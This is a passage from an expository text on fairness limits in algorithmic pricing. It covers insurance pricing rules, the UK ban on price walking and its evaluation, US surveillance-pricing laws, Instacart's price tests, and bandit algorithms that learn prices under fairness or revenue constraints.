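The method needs the data that an input limit removes. A customer's price doesn't depend on their own sex, but the software needs data on the sex of past customers to estimate μ. Asking drivers their sex is fairly uncontroversial, but many would refuse to give their race or religion. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies pricing when privacy protection obscures such traits.

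The prices may also fail to cover the insurer's costs. Suppose men in vans cost $1,200 and everyone else costs the same as before. The average cost is now $950 per driver, but the formula charges vans $990 and cars $860, an average of $925. The insurer can fix this by choosing a different P*. With shares of 70% men and 30% women, the prices become $1,020 and $880, which average $950. But 70% is no longer the actual share of men among the customers, and an auditor would need to know why the insurer chose it.

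Competition is a bigger problem for an insurer that adopts the method alone. Its car drivers pay $860 but cost $760, so a rival that only removes sex from its data can win them by charging $760. The first insurer is left with the van drivers, who pay $860 but cost $960, and loses $100 on each. The discrimination-free price is therefore unlikely to last unless the law requires every insurer to use it.

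The method also doesn't make average premiums equal. If vans really do cost $100 more, men pay $929 on average and women $874, because more men drive vans. This difference is acceptable to someone who thinks insurers should charge for the risk of driving a van, but not to someone who thinks men and women should pay the same on average. The justification for the formula also depends on assumptions about what causes claims. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes later work that traces the influence of a protected trait along separate causal paths. This would let a regulator treat the effect of sex on driving style differently from its effect on occupation, but someone would still have to decide which effects are unfair.

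### Testing prices by group

A regulator can instead let insurers build their models as they like and compare the results across groups. Colorado took this approach in a 2021 law that forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex or other protected traits through outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models, and requires them to test for such discrimination.

In the van example, a simple comparison would reveal the difference between $898 and $789 even though the model has no column for sex. But it would also flag the difference between $929 and $874, which comes entirely from the real cost of vans. A regulator must therefore decide which risk factors to allow for before comparing groups. Vans do predict claims, so if the regulator allows for every factor that predicts claims, the proxy passes the test.

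In 2026 Colorado was also preparing rules under a separate, general law on automated decisions. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The October draft kept a start date of 1 January 2027, and the state said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

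Rodriguez (2026) reports that Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims. Insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by their AI systems.

### Price walking and the renewal rule

Price walking means raising a customer's premium at each renewal because the customer is unlikely to leave. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat customers, found in 2020 that most home and motor insurers used complex techniques to identify the people least likely to switch. Some loyal customers paid very high prices, and many didn't know that insurers priced this way.

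Since 1 January 2022, an insurer may not set a renewal price above the "equivalent new business price", roughly what the same person would pay as a new customer. The rule restricts the price itself, so it applies even if the model never uses how long someone has been a customer. The insurer may still charge for risk and charge loyal customers less.

Most of the detail in the FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* is about what makes a new-customer price "equivalent" to a renewal price. The insurer must assume that the customer is buying through the channel they first used, and each price-comparison website counts as a separate channel. The insurer must also deduct any discount, voucher or cashback that the customer would get if they were new. For example, if a new customer on one website pays £300 and receives a £30 voucher, someone who first bought through that website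 can pay at most £270 at renewal. If new customers who phone pay £330 for the same cover, someone who first bought by phone can pay up to £330.

The insurer has to include what it has learned about the customer's risk, such as data from a device that records driving. If it no longer sells the policy, it must find the closest one that it or its group sells and adjust the price fairly for differences in cover. It may not close a channel, move customers to a new company or sell them a superficially different policy in order to charge them more.

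Vouchers reduce the permitted renewal price, but a percentage chance of winning back the premium does not, because the FCA counts it as a non-cash incentive. A 10% chance of winning back £300 is worth £30 on average, the same as a £30 voucher. An optimiser that could choose among incentives might therefore select the prize draw, though there is no sign that insurers have exploited this loophole.

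### What the rule does to an optimiser

The cap on renewal prices depends on the insurer's own price for new customers, so the software can comply by lowering the renewal price or raising the new-customer price. Suppose each policy costs the insurer £150, and it sells 1,000 − 4n policies to new customers at price n and 450 − r renewals at price r. Without the rule, the most profitable prices are £200 for new customers and £300 for renewals. With r ≤ n as a hard constraint, both become £220. The insurer sells 350 policies either way, but its profit falls from £32,500 to £24,500.

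At £220, the shadow price of the rule is £160 per pound of difference between the two prices, so a linear penalty with a smaller weight wouldn't enforce the limit.

The constraint does not always lower renewal prices. Suppose the insurer has 50% more renewing customers. Its best price for selling to both groups is then about £227, for a profit of roughly £32,800. If it instead charges everyone £300, it sells nothing to new customers but earns £33,750 from renewals alone. Charging everyone the same price complies with r ≤ n, but renewing customers still pay what they did before the rule.

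### What happened to premiums

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the rule for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using policies from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

| Average price | New, 2019–2021 | Existing, 2019–2021 | New, 2022–early 2024 | Existing, 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £272.02 | £222.36 | £271.53 |
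| Motor | £458.24 | £437.48 | £569.38 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the difference fell from £95 to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers still benefited in real terms, because their premiums stayed flat while inflation was high. In motor insurance, the difference grew from £21 to £109, with new customers paying more. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because long-standing motor customers are safer on average and had previously been paying too much for their risk.

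Average prices alone can't show whether price walking stopped if a shrinking difference counts as success in one market and a growing one in the other. Profit margins are better evidence. Before the rule, expected margins rose the longer someone had been a customer, and afterwards they rose much less. Some of the remaining rise may be lawful, since people who care less about price are more likely both to choose a more expensive policy and to renew it. Margins are also imperfect evidence, because several insurers changed how they estimated claims costs during the period.

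Chan and colleagues estimated the effect on overall prices by comparing groups of policies where price walking had been common with groups where it had been rare. The rule lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59, and had no statistically significant effect on home premiums. The central estimate is a saving of £1.6 billion for motor customers over ten years, whereas the FCA had predicted £2.5 billion for motor and £4.2 billion for both markets. The rule applied to every insurer, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The data also couldn't show which customers gained or lost. The rule may have raised prices for some poor customers who switched every year and lowered them for some rich customers who never switched.

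### Records and attestations

An insurer must keep written records of how it checks that its prices don't rise systematically with how long someone has been a customer. These records, which the FCA can ask to see, include the insurer's tests, the controls on its pricing models and how it resolved any ambiguity in the rules.

At first, a senior manager also had to attest each year that the firm had complied. Insurance Age's *Under 20% of firms meet FCA expectations on attestation records* reports that in an early review only 11 of 66 firms had records that met the regulator's expectations. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the attestation from 1 August 2025 as part of an effort to reduce reporting, but firms must still keep records. The FCA's *CP25/35* (2025) then proposed dropping three of the data returns that the FCA had introduced to monitor the rule.

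Chan and colleagues report that technical errors, such as a system failing to use a customer's updated details, were common and caused most breaches. The FCA found some breaches by investigating unusual patterns in firms' data returns. With fewer returns, the FCA may have to rely more on complaints, but a customer whose renewal price is slightly too high has little reason to suspect an error.

### New brands, basic policies and premium finance

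Before the rule began, the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing* warned that insurers might raise prices for new customers and sell more add-ons at higher prices. Chan and colleagues found no significant change in whether policies included common features, such as breakdown cover, or offered them as extras. They did find that compulsory excesses, the part of each claim that the customer pays, were higher in motor insurance, but they couldn't attribute this to the rule.

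The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one comparison website almost tripled. Household budgets were tight, so customers may have wanted cheaper cover. But an insurer can also use a basic policy to attract new customers while keeping the price of its existing policy high. Chan and colleagues describe a similar strategy called brand cycling. An insurer prices one brand low to win customers, raises that brand's price for everyone once it has enough of them, and uses another brand to attract new ones. This repeats the £300 result above across several brands. The ban on moving existing customers may not prevent it, because they stay with the same brand. The FCA judges such cases individually.

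Insurers can also recover lost income through premium finance, which lets customers pay monthly, usually with interest. Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study* reports that, before the renewal rule, the FCA found insurers and intermediaries earned their profits mainly from products such as add-ons and premium finance. The rule covers both, so an insurer can't charge renewing customers a higher interest rate or add-on price than new ones, but it can raise either for everyone.

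The FCA's *Premium Finance Market Study* (2026) reports that the average annual interest rate in its sample fell from 23.3% at the end of 2022 to 19.2% in 2026. This is evidence against a lasting shift of profits into interest charges, although the comparison starts a year after the renewal rule and would miss any earlier increase. The FCA had also been pressing firms to justify high rates.

Many insurers set a single profit target for premiums, finance and add-ons, so a limit on one can affect the others. The FCA decided against requiring interest-free finance because it expected this to raise premiums for everyone and possibly leave some people without cover. It also rejected a cap on interest rates because firms charging less than the cap might raise their rates to match it. Instead, it has kept up pressure on individual firms, as McGee (2026) reported in October in *FCA vows to keep pressure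 on premium finance APRs*.

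## Personalised prices under fairness limits

The British renewal rule compares two prices for the same person. A seller with enough data can set a different price for each group it can identify, or even for each shopper. Anyone who wants to limit this has to decide what should be equal between the groups.

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) analyse four answers in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*. In the paper, a person's valuation is the most they would pay, and their consumer surplus is the valuation minus the price, or zero if they don't buy.

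- Price fairness means that both groups face the same price.
- Demand fairness means that the same share of each group buys, so the groups have equal access.
- Surplus fairness means that the average surplus per person is the same in both groups.
- No-purchase valuation fairness means that the people who don't buy have the same average valuation in both groups. Someone who would have paid a lot loses more by going without.

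Suppose a company sells a song download, which costs it nothing to supply, to two groups of 1,000 people. Valuations in the first group are spread evenly between zero and $1, and in the second between zero and 60 cents. The most profitable prices are 50 cents and 30 cents. Half of each group buys at these prices, so the groups have equal access, and the company earns $250 + $150 = $400. However, the average surplus is 12.5 cents in the first group and 7.5 cents in the second. To equalise surplus, the company would raise the first price to about 56 cents and lower the second to about 26 cents. To equalise prices, it would instead have to lower the first and raise the second.

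Cohen and colleagues prove that if the groups' average valuations differ, no prices can satisfy all four definitions, which require equal prices, equal shares of buyers, equal average surplus and equal average valuations among non-buyers. When valuations are spread evenly from zero, as they are here, the only two definitions that can hold together are equal prices and equal average valuations among non-buyers.

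### One price in two markets

If the company must charge everyone the same price p, in dollars, its revenue while both groups are buying is

1,000p(1 − p) + 1,000p(1 − p/0.6)

The company earns the most from a single price at 37.5 cents, where it makes $375, or 6.25% less than before. It still sells 1,000 songs, but more of them go to people who value them highly, so the buyers' total surplus rises from $200 to $237.50. The first group gains about $70, and the second loses about $33 because its price rises by 7.5 cents. If the second group is poorer, equal prices help buyers overall but leave the poorer ones worse off.

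Now suppose that nobody in the second group would pay more than 30 cents. Separate prices of 50 and 15 cents earn $325. The best single price at which both groups buy is about 23 cents, which earns $231. The company earns more by charging everyone 50 cents, which brings in $250 from the first group and nothing from the second. The limit then benefits no one, because the first group pays the same price as before, the company loses $75 and the second group loses $37.50 in surplus. With groups of equal size and no costs, this happens whenever the second group's highest valuation is less than a third of the first group's.

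| Limit | Prices, second group up to 60¢ | Revenue | Buyers' surplus | Prices, second group up to 30¢ | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50¢, 30¢ | $400 | $200 | 50¢, 15¢ | $325 | $163 |
| Equal prices | 37.5¢ for all | $375 | $238 | 50¢ for all | $250 | $125 |
| Equal access | 50¢, 30¢ | $400 | $200 | 50¢, 15¢ | $325 | $163 |
| Equal surplus | 56¢, 26¢ | $394 | $197 | 61¢, 9¢ | $299 | $150 |
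| Equal no-purchase valuation | 37.5¢ for all | $375 | $238 | 23¢ for all | $231 | $304 |

In this example, the last limit prevents the exclusion. Charging everyone 50 cents would break the limit, because non-buyers would value the song at 25 cents on average in the first group and 15 cents in the second. Cohen and colleagues find that this limit always raises total welfare, meaning profit plus consumer surplus, when valuations are spread evenly. In other markets it can still leave a group without buyers, and the welfare gain is less reliable with other demand curves.

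Equal access makes no difference here only because the song costs nothing to supply. If the company paid a 10-cent royalty on each download, 45% of the first group and 42% of the second (in the 60-cent market) would buy at the most profitable prices. Equalising those shares would move each price by about a cent and slightly reduce both profit and surplus. In the evenly spread model, limits on access or surplus never raise total welfare. But a dollar has the same weight in that total whether the buyer is rich or poor. Equal surplus gives the second group $98 instead of $75, so someone who cares most about that group might accept the lower total.

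### Partial limits

A price limit can also allow the two groups' prices to differ by a set amount. In the market where the second group pays at most 30 cents, suppose the prices may differ by up to 4 cents. The company then charges about 26 and 22 cents and earns $251, slightly more than it would earn by selling only to the first group. Buyers' surplus rises to $283. If the prices may differ by only 3 cents, keeping both groups earns the company just $246, so it gives up the second group and goes back to charging 50 cents. Buyers' surplus then falls to $125.

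Cohen and colleagues find more generally that welfare is highest just before the seller stops serving a group and lowest just after. They also find that the first small reduction in the price gap adds the most welfare for the least lost profit. A regulator who doesn't know customers' valuations would therefore do better to allow some price gap than to require equal prices.

A fixed penalty on each cent of price difference can't produce the 4-cent result. At $2.90 a cent, the prices stay about 16 cents apart. At $3, the software charges both groups 50 cents, which eliminates the penalty but is more than the second group will pay. A penalty on only the part of the difference above 4 cents works if it is at least about $4.80 for each cent above 4.

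Removing a protected trait from the data may not narrow the gap in access between groups. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, 42% of one group and 57% of the other buy. The seller can set prices by another trait but not by the protected one. Any price change that keeps everyone in the market moves both percentages by the same amount, so the gap stays at 15 percentage points.

These results assume a monopolist that already knows what each group would pay. Chen and Lyu (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, study a seller that has to learn this while obeying the fairness limit.

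### When different prices widen access

In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) argue that equal access matters more than equal prices for some products, such as vaccines, whose benefits reach people other than the buyer. They used a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. They estimated demand from the answers and compared three ways of setting the price.

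| Pricing | Low-income people buying | Revenue compared with one price |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 24.2% | — |
| One price per income group | 26.7% | 10% lower |
| Personalised prices | 27.5% | 1.7% higher |

Personalised prices did slightly better on both counts. However, the survey recorded what people said they would do, not actual vaccine purchases at these prices. The middle row's revenue is also puzzling, because a seller who can choose two prices could set them equal and so should never earn less than with one. Kallus and Zhou report a similar pattern for small loans, where personalised interest rates would have brought in more women and low-income borrowers but raised rates for some others.

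Personalised pricing can burden a disadvantaged group. Kallus and Zhou give two examples. The test-preparation company Princeton Review set prices by postcode and ended up charging Asian customers more. The office-supplies chain Staples charged more in areas far from rival shops, which were mostly rural. Low-income people pay less under personalised pricing if they are more sensitive to price, but more if they have fewer alternatives.

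Kallus and Zhou also describe a seller's problem that combines a hard limit on the difference in average prices with a bonus in the score for access. A weight suits a soft preference such as access. In the song example, a bonus of 10 cents for each sale to the group that pays at most 30 cents would lower that group's price from 15 to 10 cents. Two-thirds of the group would then buy instead of half, and the company would give up about $8 in revenue.

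### US laws on surveillance pricing

American lawmakers have mostly chosen input limits on personal data, and their laws don't require equal prices, access or surplus.

New York State began by requiring disclosure. Since 10 November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm to personalise prices has had to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) reports that the National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law on free-speech grounds and lost in a federal district court.

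In June 2026 the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the label with a ban. Sellers could not use an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, or collect personal data for that purpose. They could still change prices for everyone as demand changed, if they disclosed this. Loeb & Loeb list exceptions for regulated insurers and some credit decisions. Loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as veterans would remain legal if they were open to anyone who met the published conditions. According to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), Governor Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill and had not signed it by 13 November. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

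Other places moved faster. Maryland's ban, in force since 1 October 2026, covers only food retailers and third-party delivery services. Connecticut passed a similar ban and also requires sellers to disclose personalised pricing. On 23 July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). In October, Seattle became the first city with a ban.

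New York City's council passed its own bill on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. It covers shops and websites and exempts genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes and lower prices for students. Mayor Mamdani supports it. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, published after the vote, EPIC, a privacy group that had testified for the bill, urged him to sign it.

### Arguments over the bans

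New York City Council speaker Julie Menin called surveillance pricing an "insidious and predatory corporate practice" (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The council cited a whistleblower at a ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley the practice is "viscerally offensive to consumers", who used to be essentially anonymous when a seller set the price.

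Critics mostly defend personalised discounts. Uber, whose delivery service lets restaurants target offers using customers' past orders, said the city's ban would make it "harder for small restaurants with limited marketing budgets to reach customers". Menin replied that the bill wouldn't affect discounts. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, made a similar objection to an earlier draft of the state bill in *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026). It agreed that sellers shouldn't use surveillance pricing to charge anyone more than the standard price, but wanted them to be free to charge less.

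The song example partly supports the critics. If the company uses browsing history to find the people who would pay at most 30 cents, a ban on personal data could lead it to charge everyone 50 cents. The exemptions reduce this risk. If those people are mostly students, the company can publish a student price of 15 cents. But if they are simply poor, the company may have no eligibility condition that is easy to publish and check.

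A ban that applied only to prices above the standard one would be easy to evade. The company could set its standard price at $1, which almost no one would pay, and call every personalised price a discount. The state bill is meant to prevent this by requiring that discounts be open to everyone who qualifies and not depend on an individual's surveillance data.

It is unclear how many shoppers any of these laws would affect. Many of the companies under suspicion deny using the practice, and Smalley notes that public evidence is limited. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

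### What a $1,000 fine deters

New York City's bill forbids surveillance pricing outright, but a company that thinks only about profit would read it as a flat penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Suppose a ride-hailing app uses personal data to add $2 to a fare. If the city fines a share q of such violations at the maximum, the expected fine is $1,000 × q, so the markup pays whenever

q < 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

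Over a million rides, the app would collect an extra $2 million. The city would have to issue 2,000 fines averaging $1,000 to cancel that, or 8,000 averaging $250.

The larger the markup, the more often the city must fine breaches to make them unprofitable. Kim describes a television whose price in Target's app differed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store. With a $1,000 fine, a $100 markup is profitable unless the city fines more than 10% of cases. If it fines 0.5%, the expected fine is $5, so an optimiser would drop the $2 markups and keep the $100 ones, and the fine would protect the shoppers who were losing least.

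Detection is difficult because each passenger sees only one fare, and a $2 difference has many innocent explanations. But the company's records cover every ride, so a single investigation could expose every markup. If there were a 1% chance that the city would obtain the records and fine every ride at the maximum, the expected fine would be $10 per ride, making the $2 markup unprofitable. The fines for a million rides would total $1 billion, though, and the city might well settle for far less.

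The state bill has higher maximum penalties of $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, according to WSGR Data Advisor. If a seller's profits from a violation exceed the maximum, the penalty can rise to match them. At $20,000, a $2 markup loses money on average once the state fines more than one violation in 10,000. According to ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*, local officers could enforce the law alongside the attorney general, which might raise the chance of a fine. An earlier version also let customers sue, but legislators removed that provision during negotiations.

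The attorney general could also seek refunds and an injunction, a court order to stop. If the app expected to collect $2 million a year for five years, an injunction after the first year would cost it $8 million in future gains. The breach would still be profitable unless the company had to refund the first $2 million. The stronger deterrent is the penalty for disobeying the order, which a court can keep raising until the company complies, just as the Lagrangian method raises the weight on a penalty term until the constraint is met.

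Customers may punish the company as well. Kallus and Zhou cite studies in which people reacted strongly to prices they thought unfair, and researchers have suggested this reaction as one reason retailers avoid very fine price discrimination. The $2 million gain would disappear if news of the personalised prices drove away 20,000 customers who each brought in $100 of profit. New York's disclosure label makes such a reaction more likely because it tells customers about the practice when they see the price. An optimiser trained on past sales won't account for a scandal that hasn't happened before, so the owner would have to add this cost to the calculation by hand.

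## Price experiments that must stay within limits

The grocery-delivery company Instacart faced a scandal in December 2025 after Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, exposed its price tests. Instacart's Eversight software let grocers show different shoppers different prices for the same item to learn how sales respond to price. Instacart said the prices involved no personal data.

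In September 2025, the investigators had volunteers open the same store on Instacart at the same moment and add the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. Most volunteers joined by video call, and a small group met in a conference room. The tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 had files complete enough to use.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99 while 62% saw it at $4.89. The whole basket there cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. The volunteers weren't a representative sample of Americans, but a representative sample wasn't needed to show that prices differed.

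The investigators found no statistically meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. This fits Instacart's account that it assigned shoppers to groups at random for short periods, with some seeing slightly more than the usual price and others slightly less. Instacart objected strongly to an estimate that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The estimate multiplies the $17,424 such a household spends annually by 7%, the average variation in basket totals. A family would lose that much only if it landed in an expensive group all year, which is unlikely if the assignment is random.

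On 22 December Instacart ended the tests. Shoppers at the same shop now see the same item prices at the same time, though grocers can still charge different prices at different shops. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, grocers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts. Price tests could therefore move to discounts, because a grocer that lists crackers at $4.89 for all shoppers but gives half of those shoppers a 90-cent coupon is still testing prices.

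The tests broke a norm that limits on personal data don't cover. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing, which it defined as using personal data to set prices by what an individual will pay, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A random test falls outside that definition. Yet the FTC's chairman said people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see it too, and a random test defeats that expectation as much as a personalised price does. In a survey described in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), 72% of recent Instacart users didn't want the company to charge people different prices for any reason. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain their pricing, but it has made no finding against Instacart.

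### Why the software has to experiment

Suppose the battery shop has always charged $6 on ordinary days and sold 40 packs. Its records fit the demand formula 100 − 10p, for which $6 is the best price. They fit 70 − 5p equally well, but then the best price is $8, which would earn $180 a day instead of $160. The shop could charge $6 for years without learning which formula is right. A few days at $7 would show it, because the shop would sell about 30 packs a day under the first formula and 35 under the second. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a seller who always charges whatever currently looks best learns too little and earns poor revenue. The paper's own method starts by charging a fixed set of test prices for about √T of the T selling periods.

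Regret is what the seller loses by not knowing demand from the start:

regret = Σ (R* − R(pₜ)), summed over rounds 1 to T

Here R* is what the best allowed price would earn in a round, and R(pₜ) is what the price in round t earns on average. If the true demand is 70 − 5p, each day at $6 adds $20 to the regret, so staying at $6 makes regret grow in proportion to T. A good algorithm makes regret grow more slowly, often in proportion to √T, which is only 100 after 10,000 rounds. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

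Some limits don't prevent price experiments, because the software can check them before it charges anything. It can test any price up to a cap of $6.60, or any pair of prices no more than 10 cents apart. Instacart's new rule can also be checked in advance, but it slows learning. A grocer now has to compare different shops or different weeks, and the effect of a storm in the second week can be mistaken for the effect of a price change.

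Other limits depend on demand, which the software is trying to learn. Chen and Lyu point out that a seller can't guarantee equal access in the first few periods, because it hasn't yet seen who buys at which price. A revenue floor has the same problem.

### Keeping a revenue floor

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time while it experiments. (A bandit problem is one in which software repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the one it picked, like a gambler at a row of slot machines.) If the usual price earns R₀ per round on average and the company can risk a share α of that, the limit is

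R(p₁) + … + R(pₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × R₀, for every round t

In each round the algorithm takes four steps.

1. It calculates a range for each price that very probably contains the price's average revenue. The ranges narrow as sales come in.
2. It picks the price whose range has the highest top end.
3. It adds up the revenue so far and the revenue from this round, assuming that every test price earns only the bottom of its range.
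4. If this pessimistic total meets the floor, it charges the price it picked. If not, it charges the usual price.

Suppose the battery shop applies this to its daily profit of $160, with α at 10%. The floor rises by $144 a day, so each day at the usual price builds up $16 of slack. An untested price might earn nothing and use up $144, so the shop has to wait nine days before trying one. If the tests show that the new price earns at least $130, another day of it uses up at most $14, so one ordinary day builds up enough slack for one test day. Once the tests show that it earns at least $144, testing it needs no slack.

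The floor holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where the owner chooses δ. A simpler method is to charge the usual price until there is enough slack to cover all the revenue that learning might lose. In the worst case, this multiplies regret by about 1/(α × R₀), with revenue scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is 10% and the usual price earns half the maximum, that factor is 20. The method of Wu and colleagues only adds a fixed term to the ordinary regret, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case.

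The floor applies to the running total, so nine good days can offset a disastrous one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter floor, which applies in every round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to software whose options change from round to round and to companies that don't know exactly what their current strategy earns.

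None of these floors protects customers. A gouging price passes the check easily once the software has seen how much it earns.

### Exploring outwards from a safe price

Safe-set methods can protect customers if the owner already knows one price that satisfies the limit. Suppose at least 40% of low-income customers must buy the batteries, and long records show that 50% do at $6. If the owner is sure that raising the price lowers this share by at most 10 percentage points per dollar, every price up to $7 keeps the share at 40% or above, and the software may test any of them. If it tests $7 and finds that the share is very probably at least 45%, it can then treat prices up to $7.50 as safe too.

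In general, the software may charge p if some price q that it has already tested satisfies

low(q) − M × |p − q| ≥ 40%

where low(q) is the bottom of the range for the share who buy at q, and M is the most that share can change per dollar. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, share(pₜ) ≥ 40% in every round. The software approaches the limit from the lawful side, whereas the adjusting weight in the battery example started at $11 and came down.

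The method's weak point is M, an assumption about prices that nobody has tried. If many customers have exactly $7 to spend, the share could collapse at $7.01, and the software could not predict the drop. A cautious owner can set M high, but then the safe set grows slowly. The method also can't cross a stretch of unsafe prices to reach a better safe price beyond it.

### Allowing early breaches

Primal-dual methods need neither a safe starting price nor a value for M. They apply the Lagrangian update while the software is still learning, so the weight on the limit rises after each breach. Write g(pₜ) for the amount by which round t breaks the limit. A typical guarantee is

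g(p₁) + … + g(p_T) ≤ C × √T

for some constant C. The total breach may keep growing, but the average per round shrinks towards zero. If C is one percentage point, then over 10,000 rounds the share of low-income buyers may fall short by 100 points in total, or a hundredth of a point per round. Rounds with room to spare count as negative breaches here, unless the algorithm clips them to zero as Yuan and Lamperski's does.

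This kind of guarantee suits a limit on a total, such as seats on a plane or stock in a warehouse, because using too much early does no harm if the seller can use less later. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) describes a pricing method for limited stock that tests evenly spaced prices within narrower and narrower ranges, then repeats the best price until the time or the stock runs out. But the guarantee poorly suits a limit that protects each customer, because most of the breach affects the first customers.

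### Learning prices under a fairness limit

Chen and Lyu study a seller with two groups of customers and unknown demand. Let b₁ and b₂ be the prices that would earn the most from each group with no limit. The fairness limit is

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ k × |b₁ − b₂|

with k between 0 and 1. In the song example, b₁ was 50 cents and b₂ was 30 cents. If k is one half, the prices may differ by up to 10 cents, and the best fair prices are about 44 and 34 cents. But a seller that is still learning doesn't know b₁ and b₂, so it doesn't know its own limit.

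Their algorithm avoids this problem by first charging both groups the same price, which satisfies the limit whatever b₁ and b₂ are. It compares two prices, discards the third of the price range that looks worst, and repeats this for each group until it has estimated b₁ and b₂ accurately enough. It then tries pairs of prices that differ by slightly less than the estimated limit, and charges the best pair for the rest of the period. With high probability, the algorithm never breaks the limit.

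Regret under this algorithm grows roughly as T to the power 4/5, and Chen and Lyu prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Without the limit, the usual rate is √T. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, regret is 1,585 with the limit and 100 without it. Regret is measured against the best pair of fair prices, so the difference comes only from learning and excludes the revenue the seller loses by having to price fairly.

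The difference arises because revenue is nearly flat around the best price. If the song company charges the first group 48 cents instead of 50, it loses only 40 cents of its $250, and at 49 cents it loses 10 cents, so an ordinary seller needs only a rough estimate of b₁. Under the fairness limit, however, estimating b₁ at 48 cents shrinks the permitted gap from 10 cents to 9 and costs $1.31, while estimating it at 49 costs 64 cents. Halving the error therefore halves the loss instead of cutting it to a quarter. Overestimating b₁ would break the limit.

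The same flatness makes b₁ hard to find. After a rounds of testing, the error in the estimate is about a^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Each test round costs a roughly constant amount, and each later round loses an amount proportional to the error, which gives

regret ≈ a + T × a^(−1/4)

Testing longer raises the first term and lowers the second. Both terms equal T^(4/5) when a = T^(4/5).

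The seller can't avoid this by learning from ordinary sales, because b₁ and b₂ may be far from the fair prices. Chen and Lyu's proof uses two markets whose demand differs only at low prices that a fair seller has no other reason to charge. A seller that never tries those prices can't tell which market it is in, so it doesn't know which limit applies.

The result also depends on demand having no known formula. If demand were known to be a straight line, a sale at any price would improve the estimate of the whole line, and Chen and Lyu think a better rate may be possible. They also cite a 2021 paper by Cohen, Miao and Wang that reaches √T with a demand formula and a fixed gap, such as 10 cents. When k = 0, prices must be equal, and √T is possible again because the limit then contains nothing unknown.

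A regulator could therefore make learning much cheaper by choosing a limit that the seller can calculate. Chen and Lyu defend the relative limit because one value of k works for every product, whereas a 10-cent gap is large for a song and trivial for a car. A limit on the percentage difference between the two prices would also work for every product, but they reject it because it doesn't reflect how much profit the seller gives up, which regulators usually consider. Still, the percentage limit looks better for a seller that has to comply from the first sale and for an inspector who has to check compliance, since applying it requires only the two prices.

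### Softening the limit

Chen and Lyu's penalised version subtracts

γ × max(0, |M₁ − M₂| − k × |M₁* − M₂*|)

where M is whatever should be similar between the groups, such as the share who buy, and the starred values are what it would be at b₁ and b₂. This version can handle equal access, which a hard limit can't enforce before the seller has any data. It doesn't make learning faster. Regret, now including the penalties, still grows as T^(4/5), and again no algorithm can do substantially better, because the penalty contains the same unknown quantities as the hard limit.

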